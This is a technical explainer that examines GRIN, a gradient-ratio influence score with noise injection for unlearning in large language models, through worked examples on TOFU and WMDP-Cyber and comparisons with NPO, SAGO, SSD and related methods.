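# Gradient-ratio influence estimation and noise injection for unlearning in large language models

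## What unlearning asks of a language model, and how it is measured

Machine unlearning means trying to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen some of its training data, without retraining it from scratch. The demand for unlearning in large language models has several sources. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, authors and publishers object to models that reproduce their work, and some developers want to remove knowledge that helps with, for example, attacks on computer systems. Deleting the documents does not change a model already trained on them, because their effect is stored in billions of numerical weights. *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (Anjarlekar and Pombra, 2026) proposes GRIN, a method that looks for the weights most involved with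 the unwanted data, adds random noise to them and then fine-tunes (trains a little further) only those weights.

### The ideal result

The forget set holds the data whose effect should be removed, and the retain set holds the data on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. In the textbook case, the two sets make up the whole training set. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as imitating the retrained model, meaning a model trained on the retain set alone. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey, defines the same goal in terms of outputs, so that unlearning should find a model whose probability distribution over answers is as close as possible to the retrained model's distribution, $p^*$. Asked about a person in the forget set, a retrained model would guess fluently and mostly wrongly, as it does about anyone it has not learned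 about, rather than give no answer or produce gibberish.

Retraining achieves this by definition, but few developers can afford it. The training data run to trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and a developer with a steady stream of erasure requests would never finish retraining. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds that outside auditors cannot build the retrained model even for comparison, because they have no access to proprietary training data. Some schemes split the data in advance and retrain only the affected part, but they don't work for a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

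Whether researchers can compare an unlearned model with a retrained one depends on the experiment. Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, distinguish two set-ups. In the first, researchers fine-tune a model on new material and then try to remove part of it. Producing the retrained model takes only one more short round of fine-tuning, so the comparison is possible. In the second, they try to remove knowledge from the original training without knowing which documents it came from or where those documents are. The forget set is then just a sample of text on the topic, and the retrained model is hypothetical.

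### Losses and gradients

The running example is the question "What genre of books does Carmen Montenegro predominantly write in?" It comes from TOFU (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark about invented authors built for unlearning research. The answer in the training data is that Montenegro "predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction".

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on an answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each actual token, averaged over the answer's tokens. A token with probability 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6, so a low loss means that the model assigned high probabilities to the tokens in the answer.

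The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly. A large positive value means that raising the weight would raise the loss quickly, while a value near zero means that small changes to the weight hardly affect the loss on this piece of text. Ordinary training repeatedly computes the gradient and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Computing the gradient once on the forget set and once on the retain set gives each weight a forget gradient and a retain gradient, which are the only information about the data that GRIN's score uses.

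### Grad-Diff, NPO and PO

Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model on an objective with two parts. Anjarlekar and Pombra write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; -L_f(\theta) + \lambda L_r(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the losses on the forget and retain sets, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much the retain set counts. The minus sign means that a higher forget loss is better. With $\lambda = 0$ only the forgetting is left, and the procedure is plain gradient ascent, which is training in reverse. Anjarlekar and Pombra use $\lambda = 1$ throughout.

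This formula is slightly too narrow to cover every method. *SOUL* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) writes the first part as an unspecified forget term, to be defined for each method. That is safer, because one of the methods below *minimises* a loss on the forget questions. In what follows, suppose that Carmen Montenegro is in the forget set and that the model initially gives the true answer $y$ to the question $x$ a probability of 0.9.

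Gradient difference, or Grad-Diff, takes the objective literally:

$$L_{\text{GradDiff}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the answer given the question, $D_f$ and $D_r$ are the forget and retain sets, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The formulas here omit the division by answer length. Each step lowers the probability of "Historical Fiction" while the retain term helps preserve the answers about other authors. The formula doesn't specify what should replace "Historical Fiction" or when to stop. Cutting the probability from 0.9 to 0.009 improves the objective as much as cutting it again to 0.00009, although the second cut is pointless. Zhang and colleagues traced the usual failure of gradient ascent to this lack of a bound. Utility, meaning performance on everything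 outside the forget set, drops towards zero within a short period of training, and the model produces gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse, and in their experiments a retain term did not prevent it. Maini and colleagues print a sample from another variant of gradient ascent in which an answer about an author's career ends by repeating the word "running".

Negative preference optimisation, NPO, is the repair that Zhang and colleagues propose. They borrow from preference training, where a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and keep only the worse half, which is the answer in the forget set:

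$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The ratio cannot fall below zero, so neither can the loss. The gradient turns out to be that of gradient ascent multiplied, for each example, by a factor

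$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

For the Carmen question with $\beta = 1$, the factor starts at 1 and falls to about 0.18 when the probability of the true answer has dropped from 0.9 to 0.09, and to about 0.02 when it reaches 0.009. The push therefore weakens as the true answer becomes less likely. In a simplified logistic-regression setting, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

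The NPO loss has no retain term, but the version that did best on TOFU adds one. Raising that term's weight from 0 to 2 improved forgetting as well as utility. This surprised Zhang and colleagues, who guess that the retain term preserves the sentence templates while the NPO term removes the particular facts. If that is right, a successfully unlearned model would say in a grammatical sentence that Carmen Montenegro writes Romance, which is about what a retrained model would produce. However, NPO's gentler updates can also remove less of the targeted data. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared unlearning objectives through their gradients, and in its experiments plain gradient ascent removed that data more strongly than NPO.

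Anjarlekar and Pombra describe NPO as training the model to prefer neutral or safe completions. The loss above contains no preferred completion. Their description fits preference optimisation, PO, rather better:

$$L_{\text{PO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{idk}}\mid x)\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $y_{\text{idk}}$ is a refusal such as "I do not know the answer", which Maini and colleagues draw from a list of 100 phrasings. Both terms are ordinary training towards a stated target, so there is no runaway. The model learns to meet the Carmen question with a refusal, and "Historical Fiction" becomes less likely only because the refusal takes up the probability. (The name is a bit of an accident. Maini and colleagues also tried a genuine preference loss, found it unstable, and settled for plain training on refusals.)

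A retrained model would not refuse, so a PO run can fully meet its objective and still produce a model that is easy to distinguish from a retrained one. Ren and colleagues therefore classify refusal training as suppression, and the gradient-ascent family, including NPO, as methods that are at least intended to achieve removal. Zhang and colleagues also found that refusal-trained models tend to answer "I don't know" to common-knowledge questions.

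GRIN can be combined with any of these methods, because it restricts which weights the fine-tuning may change and leaves the choice of loss open. It was tested with all three.

### Two meanings of "influence"

Unlearning is usually defined as removing the influence of some data from a model. Data influence is how much the model differs from one trained without that data, such as Carmen Montenegro's entries. One could measure it by training a second model without those entries, or estimate it with influence functions, an approximation that Jia and colleagues use as the starting point for their own method.

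Parameter influence is how much the loss on some text would change if one weight changed and the training history stayed the same. WAGLE, a 2024 method for choosing which weights to unlearn, scores weights by this kind of influence, as the formula in Li and colleagues shows, and so does GRIN. GRIN's score for a weight is the absolute forget gradient divided by the sum of the absolute retain gradient and a small constant. GRIN does not score individual training examples. It takes a given forget set and pools it into a single gradient, without estimating which examples shaped the model, although the phrase "influence estimation" in the paper's title could suggest that it does.

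### The benchmarks

TOFU contains 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, all generated by GPT-4. Maini and colleagues used invented authors so that they could control exactly how much information about them was in a model's training data. The model is first fine-tuned on all 200 authors. The task is then to make it forget 1, 5 or 10% of them (2, 10 or 20 authors) and retain the rest. Two further question sets, on real authors and on general world facts, measure how much unlearning harms the model's other knowledge. When Maini and colleagues unlearned 5% of the authors with Grad-Diff, performance fell sharply on the retained invented authors, fell less on real authors, and barely changed on world facts.

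*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models, and it suits the purpose well. However, as its creators, Maini and colleagues, acknowledge, TOFU supplies the exact retain set, while in practice finding a suitable one is part of the problem. This limitation is especially important for GRIN because its score has the retain gradient in the denominator.

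WMDP-Cyber is used in the other kind of experiment, where the model acquired the knowledge during its original training. Anjarlekar and Pombra unlearn on a corpus of cybersecurity text and then test the model with multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. Their model, Zephyr-7B-Beta, scores 45% before unlearning, so its score can fall only 20 percentage points before it reaches chance. They measure utility with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects from law to mathematics, on which the same model starts at 58.5%. A model that had broken down altogether would also score near 25% on the cyber questions, so the MMLU score is needed to distinguish it from one that had lost only the cyber knowledge.

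Unlearning on the SafePKU data aims to change behaviour, so that the model stops producing unsafe responses. The data consist of prompts in 19 categories of harm, each with two responses individually labelled safe or unsafe. Maini and colleagues deliberately left this kind of target out of TOFU because they regard it as alignment, a separate field. Anjarlekar and Pombra train the model towards the safe response where there is one and towards a stock refusal where both are unsafe. They then score the outputs for toxicity with a classifier, Toxic-BERT, and measure utility with four question-answering and reasoning tests and a measure of language quality. There is little room to reduce toxicity, since the toxic rate on the forget data before unlearning was 3.3% for Zephyr-7B-Beta and 1% for the Llama-2 model that had learned the TOFU authors.

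### The scores

ROUGE-L recall is the share of the reference answer's words that reappear, in the same order, in the model's answer. It can be misleading about whether the answer contains the fact, as the Carmen example shows. The full reference sentence has ten words, and a model that copies it but replaces "historical fiction" with "Romance" scores 0.8 despite getting the fact wrong. A model that correctly replies "Her books are historical fiction" scores only 0.2.

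Anjarlekar and Pombra introduce two scores meant to avoid this problem. For keyword accuracy, a small language model picks out the key facts in the true answer, and the score is the share of them that appear in the output. Keyword confidence is the exponential of the negative loss on those keywords, roughly the average probability the model still assigns to them, whether or not it outputs them. A model trained to refuse could plausibly do well on keyword accuracy and badly on keyword confidence. To measure utility, they also report cosine similarity accuracy, which is how often the model's answer is closer in meaning to the true answer than to any other in a pool of 20.

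The truth ratio compares probabilities directly. It is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{mean over wrong answers } \hat a \text{ of } P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\tilde a$ is the paraphrased true answer, and the exponents correct for answer length. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data. On the forget set, a higher ratio indicates more forgetting. Anjarlekar and Pombra tabulate one minus the ratio, so lower is better in their tables, and a negative entry means the wrong answers were on average more probable than the right one.

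Perplexity, the measure of language quality, is the exponential of the average loss on ordinary text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain about each next word as if ten words were equally likely.

For most of these scores, the best value on the forget set is the one a model would get if it had never seen the material, rather than an extreme. Llama-2-7B scores a ROUGE of 0.364 on TOFU questions before it is trained on any text about the authors, and 0.985 after fine-tuning. A score near zero after unlearning is therefore a sign of refusals or broken text. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) makes this point about competing methods, whose ROUGE on the forget set fell well below the retrained model's because most of their responses were nonsense.

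TOFU's official measure of forgetting, forget quality, compares the unlearned model with the ideal, a model fine-tuned on the retain set alone. It applies a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to see whether the distributions of the two models' truth ratios differ. The score is the p-value, and anything above 0.05 counts as meaningful forgetting because the test no longer detects a difference. Before unlearning, with 10% of the authors to forget, the p-value for Llama-2-7B is around $2\times10^{-19}$. Cho, Hwang and colleagues, in *Reference-specific unlearning metrics can hide the truth*, report that forget quality is highly sensitive to the tester's choice of reference answers. Anjarlekar and Pombra do not report forget quality, and their comparisons include no retrained model, so their TOFU tables show how far a score moved but not whether it moved to where a retrained model would score.

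### Reading forgetting and utility together

Forgetting and utility have to be measured together, because a method can score perfectly on one while failing on the other. Leaving the model unchanged preserves all its utility, for example, and overwriting every weight with random numbers achieves perfect forgetting. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question also forgets very well. TOFU's overall utility score is the harmonic mean of nine measurements, which keeps high scores from hiding a very low one. If eight of them are 0.9 and one is 0.01, the ordinary average is still 0.80, but the harmonic mean is 0.08.

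Between the extremes, forgetting more usually means losing some utility. All four methods that Maini and colleagues first tried on TOFU lost utility as they forgot, often a lot of it. If one method forgets slightly more than another but keeps slightly less, which is better depends on whether the user is answering an erasure request or maintaining a general-purpose assistant. A method is better for both purposes only if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

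Scores also depend on when the model is measured. In the task of forgetting 1% of TOFU, Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth gradient step and collapsed soon after. They found no pattern that would let a practitioner predict when to stop. A single pair of scores in a results table describes the model at only one step of such a run, chosen by the experimenters.

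## The gradient-ratio score, step by step

The gradient-ratio score determines which weights GRIN changes. Anjarlekar and Pombra compute it once, before unlearning starts, to find weights that strongly affect the forget-set loss but barely affect the retain-set loss.

### The procedure

The calculation begins with two gradient passes, which compute the forget gradient $G_f$ and the retain gradient $G_r$ without changing the model. For Llama-2-7B, each gradient is a list of nearly seven billion numbers.

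Some retain gradients are almost exactly zero, and dividing by them would produce enormous scores. Anjarlekar and Pombra therefore add a small constant, $\epsilon$, to every denominator. To find it they take the absolute values of all the retain gradients and pick the 5th percentile, the value that 5% of them fall below. The score of weight $i$ is then

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{|G_{f,i}|}{|G_{r,i}| + \epsilon}$$

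The method ranks all the weights by this score and builds a mask with a one for the top $p$ per cent and a zero for the rest. Weights marked with a zero stay frozen, and the mask stays the same throughout training.

### Why divide one gradient by the other

Anjarlekar and Pombra justify the ratio in words, saying that the forget gradient should be large so that changes are effective, and the retain gradient small so that those changes do little harm. The derivation below, which is not in their paper, gives conditions under which a ratio would be the right quantity to rank by.

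Suppose each weight changes by a small amount $\delta_i$. To first order, the two losses change by

$$\Delta L_f \approx \sum_i G_{f,i}\,\delta_i, \qquad \Delta L_r \approx \sum_i G_{r,i}\,\delta_i$$

Suppose also that no weight may move further than a small distance $s$, and that each one moves in whichever direction raises the forget loss. Moving weight $i$ the full distance adds $s|G_{f,i}|$ to the forget loss and at worst adds $s|G_{r,i}|$ to the retain loss. With a budget $B$ for the total damage to the retain loss, the problem is

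$$\max_x \sum_i x_i\, s|G_{f,i}| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i\, s|G_{r,i}| \le B, \quad 0 \le x_i \le 1$$

where $x_i$ is the fraction of the distance $s$ that weight $i$ moves. This is the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with goods that can be cut to size. The best strategy is greedy: take the goods with the most value per kilogram first and continue until the bag is full. Here the "value per kilogram" is $|G_{f,i}|/|G_{r,i}|$, so ranking by the ratio buys the most forgetting for a given amount of retain damage.

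The assumption that all weights can move equally far is fairly reasonable for GRIN's experiments. Anjarlekar and Pombra train with Adam, which rescales each weight's step, so early in training most weights move by similar distances whatever the size of their gradients. The assumption about direction fits Grad-Diff and NPO, which increase the forget loss. It fits PO less well, because the weights that matter most for producing a refusal may not have large gradients on the true answer.

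A bigger mismatch is that the greedy strategy stops when the damage budget runs out, whereas GRIN stops at a fixed number of weights. If the number of weights were the only limit, the best first-order choice would be the weights with the largest forget gradients, regardless of their retain gradients. The ratio is therefore a good criterion only if retain damage is the binding constraint.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *GRIN+*, use the same ratio for medical-image classifiers, although they do not cite GRIN. They also derive, to first order, the smallest weight change that raises the forget loss by a set amount while keeping the rise in the retain loss under a limit. After some simplification, this change is a step along $G_f - G_r$. The derivation supports moving the weights along this difference, but it gives no reason to select them by a ratio. For the selection, they rely on the same intuition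 as Anjarlekar and Pombra.

### An example with four weights

The table shows four invented weights with the absolute values of their gradients, and their scores for two choices of $\epsilon$.

| Weight | Forget gradient | Retain gradient | Score, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | Score, $\epsilon = 0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.001 | 9.1 | 91 |
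| D | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 2.0 | 100 |

Changing weight A strongly affects both losses, as it might if the model uses that weight to write about any author. Changing weight D hardly affects either loss.

Ranking by forget gradient alone, which Anjarlekar and Pombra include as a baseline, gives the order A, B, C, D. The gradient-ratio score gives C, B, D, A with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and D, C, B, A with $\epsilon = 0.0001$. The smaller $\epsilon$ reverses the baseline order and puts D, the nearly inert weight, first.

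Suppose the mask has room for two weights. The baseline selects A and B, which together raise the forget loss by 1.3 per unit of movement and the retain loss by up to 1.0. With the larger $\epsilon$, the score selects B and C, which raise the forget loss by 0.6 and the retain loss by 0.101. With the smaller $\epsilon$, it selects C and D, which raise the forget loss by 0.12 and the retain loss by 0.0011. C and D raise the forget loss by far the most relative to the retain loss, but they would have to move five times as far as B and C to raise the forget loss by the same amount, and the first-order approximation gets worse with distance.

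### What epsilon does

A larger $\epsilon$ makes the retain gradient matter less, and a very large $\epsilon$ gives the same ranking as the forget gradient alone. In the example, D comes first only if $\epsilon$ is below 0.000125, and A overtakes B only if $\epsilon$ is above about 1.2.

The advantage of setting $\epsilon$ to a percentile rather than a fixed constant is that rescaling the retain loss doesn't change the ranking. If the loss is multiplied by ten, for example, all the retain gradients and $\epsilon$ also grow tenfold.

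Setting $\epsilon$ at the 5th percentile has only a limited effect, though. For 95% of the weights, the retain gradient is at least as large as $\epsilon$, so adding $\epsilon$ reduces the score by half at most. The denominators of the remaining 5% all lie between $\epsilon$ and $2\epsilon$, so the forget gradient largely determines their order. The constant thus prevents extreme scores for the weights with the smallest retain gradients, but a weight at the 10th percentile still keeps most of the increase in score that comes from its tiny retain gradient. Anjarlekar and Pombra say that the 5th percentile "strikes a good balance between aggressiveness and robustness", but they publish no results for other values. Huang and Wang also use the 5th percentile, but their text computes it from the forget gradients, while their algorithm computes it from the retain gradients.

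Numerical precision could also cause trouble. Anjarlekar and Pombra run their models in FP16, a 16-bit number format whose smallest positive value is about $6\times10^{-8}$. If their code also stores gradients in that format, gradients much smaller than this become zero. If more than 5% of the retain gradients became zero, $\epsilon$ would also be zero and the score would be undefined for some weights.

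### Agreement and conflict look the same

The score uses absolute values, so it cannot distinguish whether a weight's forget and retain gradients have the same sign or opposite signs. If they have the same sign, moving the weight to raise the forget loss also raises the retain loss. If they have opposite signs, that movement lowers the retain loss, which is what unlearning needs.

If weight A's retain gradient were $-0.9$ instead of $+0.9$, moving A would be the best single change available, because it would produce the most forgetting and also improve the retained answers. Its score would still be about 0.88, the lowest of the four. The fine-tuning stage uses signed gradients, so it could take advantage of this agreement between forgetting and retention, but only in weights that the mask leaves free to change.

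Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) defend absolute values in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, arguing that a weight's importance does not depend on the direction of its gradient. They fine-tune a copy of the original model on the forget set, record how each weight changes, and subtract those changes from the model that needs to forget. They scale each subtraction by roughly $|G_f|/(|G_f|+|G_r|)$, which ranks weights in the same order as the plain ratio. However, their plots suggest that direction matters. For most of the 30 weights with the largest values in the change to be applied when unlearning 1% of TOFU, the change pointed towards a higher retain loss. Across weights more widely, the relation between the change and the retain gradient varied.

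Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, provide better evidence that signs are useful. Their method, SAGO, compares the two gradients weight by weight at every training step. Where forgetting and retention pull a weight the same way, SAGO applies the forget gradient, and where they pull in opposite directions, it applies only the retain gradient. (Xiao and colleagues take the forget gradient from the objective they minimise, which reverses its sign, so the signs that "match" in their notation are those that differ in the notation used here.)

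Xiao and colleagues tested SAGO on WMDP-Cyber with Zephyr-7B-Beta, the model that Anjarlekar and Pombra also use. Adding SAGO to Grad-Diff raised the MMLU score from 55.6% to 59.7%, almost the original 59.8%, while accuracy on the cyber questions stayed near chance at 26.2%. Adding it to NPO with a retain term raised MMLU from 46.8% to 58.5% and also made the model forget slightly more. Most of this improvement doesn't require a test on each weight. PCGrad, an older technique that removes the part of the forget gradient that opposes the retain gradient, reached MMLU scores of 58.5% and 57.5% in the same two settings when applied to one module of the network at a time. Xiao and colleagues did not test gradient-ratio masks, so it is unknown how much a sign test would improve one.

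Their measurements also indicate how common the conflict is. During Grad-Diff on WMDP-Cyber, the forgetting and retain updates had an average cosine similarity of $-0.40$, on a scale from $-1$ (opposite directions) to $1$ (the same direction). *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, uses both size and sign. Its mask removes a forgetting update only if the update opposes the retain update and is large relative to it. Under a rule like that, weight A would remain available for forgetting if its retain gradient were $-0.9$.

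Huang and Wang try to add direction to the ratio by multiplying each weight's update by

$$r_i = \max\big(0,\; 1 - \beta\,|\cos(G_{f,i}-G_{r,i},\; G_{r,i})|\big)$$

with $\beta = 0.5$. For two single numbers the cosine is just $+1$ or $-1$, so its absolute value is 1 and the factor is 0.5 for practically every weight. As printed, then, the formula halves every update and ignores direction just as the ratio does.

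Their ablation adds the components one at a time, so it still shows how the ratio performs alone. On brain scans, selecting weights by the ratio alone left the classifier with 65.2% accuracy on the retain set, against 83.6% for a retrained model. Adding class weighting, to compensate for rare diagnoses, raised accuracy to 81.9%, and adding the supposed direction factor raised it to 84.1%. The ratio by itself protected utility rather poorly here, but this result may not carry over to GRIN, because ResNet18 is a small image model and Huang and Wang apply a single calculated update with no fine-tuning to repair the damage.

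### Averages and very small gradients

The forget and retain gradients are averages over whole sets, and averaging can hide a weight's effect on single examples. Suppose a weight has a gradient of $+0.5$ on the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre and $-0.5$ on a question about another author in the forget set. The average is zero and so is the score, although both answers depend on the weight. This is partly reasonable, because moving the weight either way would weaken one answer and strengthen the other. The same cancellation in the retain set is more worrying, because the weight then appears safe to change even though changing it would damage answers about some retained authors.

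*GRAIL* (2025) avoids this by taking the absolute gradient on each example before averaging. This requires a separate gradient for every example, whereas training software normally sums gradients over a batch. When forgetting 10% of TOFU, the retain set contains 3,600 questions, each of which needs its own gradient.

A well-trained model poses a further problem, because training pushes gradients towards zero. Anjarlekar and Pombra point this out themselves when they argue for adding noise, but they don't consider what it means for a score that divides by the retain gradient. When the gradient is tiny, the second-order term can dominate:

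$$\Delta L_r \approx G_{r,i}\,\delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}H_{ii}\,\delta_i^2$$

Here $H_{ii}$ is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weight moves. Suppose weight D, which has a retain gradient of 0.0001, has a curvature of 1 and moves by 0.01. The first term is then 0.000001 and the second is 0.00005, so the score accounts for only about a fiftieth of the damage. A weight at a sharp minimum of the retain loss has zero gradient, so it appears safe to change even though moving it would raise the loss sharply.

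Small gradients are also hard to measure. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) models the gradient on a batch of data as a noisy reading of a true gradient. Suppose weight C's retain gradient is 0.0002 on one sample of the retain set and 0.012 on another. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, its score is 333 on the first sample and 8.3 on the second. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the scores are 9.8 and 4.5. A larger constant therefore makes the ranking more stable but less sensitive to the retain set.

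TOFU raises a difficulty of its own, which Anjarlekar and Pombra do not discuss. The starting model was trained on exactly the forget set plus the retain set. If that training had reached an exact minimum of its loss, the total gradient would be zero for every weight, and with $N_f$ forget examples and $N_r$ retain examples this means

$$N_f\,G_{f,i} + N_r\,G_{r,i} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{|G_{f,i}|}{|G_{r,i}|} = \frac{N_r}{N_f}$$

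If fine-tuning reached an exact minimum and the forget set were 10% of the authors, the plain ratio would be 9 for every weight with a nonzero gradient, so it could not distinguish between those weights. With $\epsilon$ in the denominator, the score would rank weights by forget gradient alone. Real fine-tuning stops short of an exact minimum, so the ratios vary, but some of that variation presumably reflects where training stopped rather than where the model stores facts about the 20 authors. This argument does not apply to WMDP-Cyber, where the forget and retain sets are not all of the model's training data.

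One way round this is to compute the gradients on an earlier model. Cai and colleagues use the model as it was before it was trained on any of the TOFU authors, and they report that this makes a negligible difference to their results. That is a slight problem for the idea of locating memories, because a model never trained on text about Carmen Montenegro has no memory of her to locate. Cai and colleagues tested this only for their scaling of updates. If the finding also holds for masks, the gradient ratio would seem to measure which weights a text about her engages, whether or not they already store anything about her.

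GRIN's mask can also go out of date, because it comes from the gradients at the starting weights, and both the noise and the fine-tuning then change those weights. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) instead learns the mask during training, accumulating the influence of the data over many steps so that extreme values in a single step do not bias the mask.

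### One weight at a time

A weight's score depends only on its own two gradients and $\epsilon$, which is the same for every weight. The score therefore treats weights independently, even though Anjarlekar and Pombra criticise WAGLE for treating weights this way and argue for considering "the joint direction they define in parameter space".

A score built from absolute gradient values cannot show whether the forget and retain gradients point in similar directions. Suppose two weights each have a forget gradient of 0.5 and a retain gradient of 0.1. To first order, raising both weights by one unit adds 1.0 to the forget loss and 0.2 to the retain loss. If the second weight's retain gradient is $-0.1$ instead, the same change still adds 1.0 to the forget loss but leaves the retain loss unchanged. The scores are identical in both cases, but the cosine similarity between the forget and retain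 gradients is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* uses this similarity to explain why selective unlearning is harder in some models than in others. When it is high, the two sets produce similar updates, so removing one damages the other. The similarity was lower in "grokked" models, which have been trained far beyond the point where they fit their training data.

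Ranking weights separately also means that GRIN tends to freeze those that matter to both sets. In the example, weight A alone accounts for 56% of the summed forget gradients, so if the unwanted knowledge is mostly in shared weights, a mask that excludes them limits how much the model can forget. *CLUE* (2025) instead first trains the neurons that matter only to the forget set, using the forget loss, and then trains the neurons that matter to both sets, using both losses. This risks more damage to the retained knowledge, but it allows the shared neurons to change.

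### How many weights to select

Anjarlekar and Pombra hypothesize that unlearning works best on a "sparse subset of model parameters", but in their TOFU experiments they search for the best $p$ among 20, 40, 60 and 80%. For Llama-2-7B that is between about 1.3 and 5.4 billion weights, which is hard to call sparse. Huang and Wang give 10 or 20% as examples. Anjarlekar and Pombra rule out values above 80% because these would be too close to fine-tuning the whole model. They don't report which $p$ they used for each result, but they say that the best value varies between tasks and leave an automatic way of choosing it to future work. They also plot keyword accuracy on TOFU against the share of weights selected and conclude that fine-tuning all of them is suboptimal. This supports freezing some weights, but the useful subset could still be most of the model.

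When $p$ is as large as 80%, the score mainly serves to exclude the weights with the lowest ratios, and the order among the rest makes no difference. If the mask in the example has room for three of the four weights, both values of $\epsilon$ exclude only A. The nearly inert weight D is still selected, but it does no harm because it no longer takes B's place. A large $p$ therefore makes GRIN less sensitive to $\epsilon$ and to mistakes at the top of the ranking, but it also weakens the claim that the method identifies the weights "most responsible for memorizing" the forget set.

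### Where the selected weights lie, and what the mask costs

Each transformer layer in these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. On TOFU with PO, the score selected a larger share of the feed-forward weights than of the attention weights. Anjarlekar and Pombra take this as a sign that the feed-forward parts are more involved in storing memorised content, and they cite earlier research that links factual knowledge to feed-forward and later layers. Their plot by depth supports the link to feed-forward layers but not the link to later ones, since the selected weights are spread fairly evenly over the layers.

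Even the feed-forward result is ambiguous. A ratio can be high because the forget gradient is large or because the retain gradient is small, and the paper doesn't show the two separately. The retain gradients may just be smaller in the feed-forward parts.

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) selects whole layers. For each layer, it computes the ratio of the forget gradient's overall size to the retain gradient's, and it updates only the layers with high ratios. This would seem unpromising if the even spread in GRIN's plot is typical. The two approaches don't necessarily conflict, though, because a few very large gradients can dominate a layer's total, whereas GRIN's plot counts every selected weight equally.

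Computing the mask takes little time compared with unlearning. Anjarlekar and Pombra list 132 for generating the mask and 2,000 for ten epochs (passes through the data) of unlearning, without giving a unit. The figures are probably seconds, since they say elsewhere that an epoch takes about three minutes on their eight A100 processors. The mask would then add about 7% to the running time. WAGLE's mask took about as long, at 124, and a random one took 0.08. Anjarlekar and Pombra give no time for fine-tuning all the weights, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning only selected weights saves any time.

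## Other scores that weigh forgetting against retention

GRIN's gradient ratio is one of a group of scores that began with work on image models in 2023. All of them use gradients to select which weights unlearning should change, and most compare the forget set with the data to keep. Their details differ enough that two scores can rank the same weights in opposite orders.

### Fisher information and the squared ratio

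The closest early relative is Selective Synaptic Dampening, or SSD, which Foster and colleagues introduced in 2023 for image classifiers. It measures a weight's importance by its Fisher information, which indicates how strongly the model's probabilities respond to a small change in that weight. For weight $i$ and a dataset $D$, this is

$$F_i(D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

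Unlearning methods estimate the Fisher information by squaring the gradient on each example and averaging the squares. The strict definition averages over answers drawn from the model, but these methods use the answers in the data. The full Fisher information is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights, which would be too large to store, so the methods keep only its diagonal, which has one number per weight.

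Because the squaring comes before the averaging, gradients of opposite sign on different examples do not cancel, as they can in GRIN's score.

SSD compares the forget set $D_f$ with the whole training set $D$, which includes the forget set. It selects weight $i$ if $F_i(D_f) > \alpha F_i(D)$, and then multiplies the weight by

$$\beta_i = \min\left(\frac{\lambda F_i(D)}{F_i(D_f)},\; 1\right)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are constants (this $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the weight on the retain loss). With $\lambda = 1$, a weight that is eight times as important to the forget set as to the training set shrinks to an eighth of its value. No fine-tuning follows.

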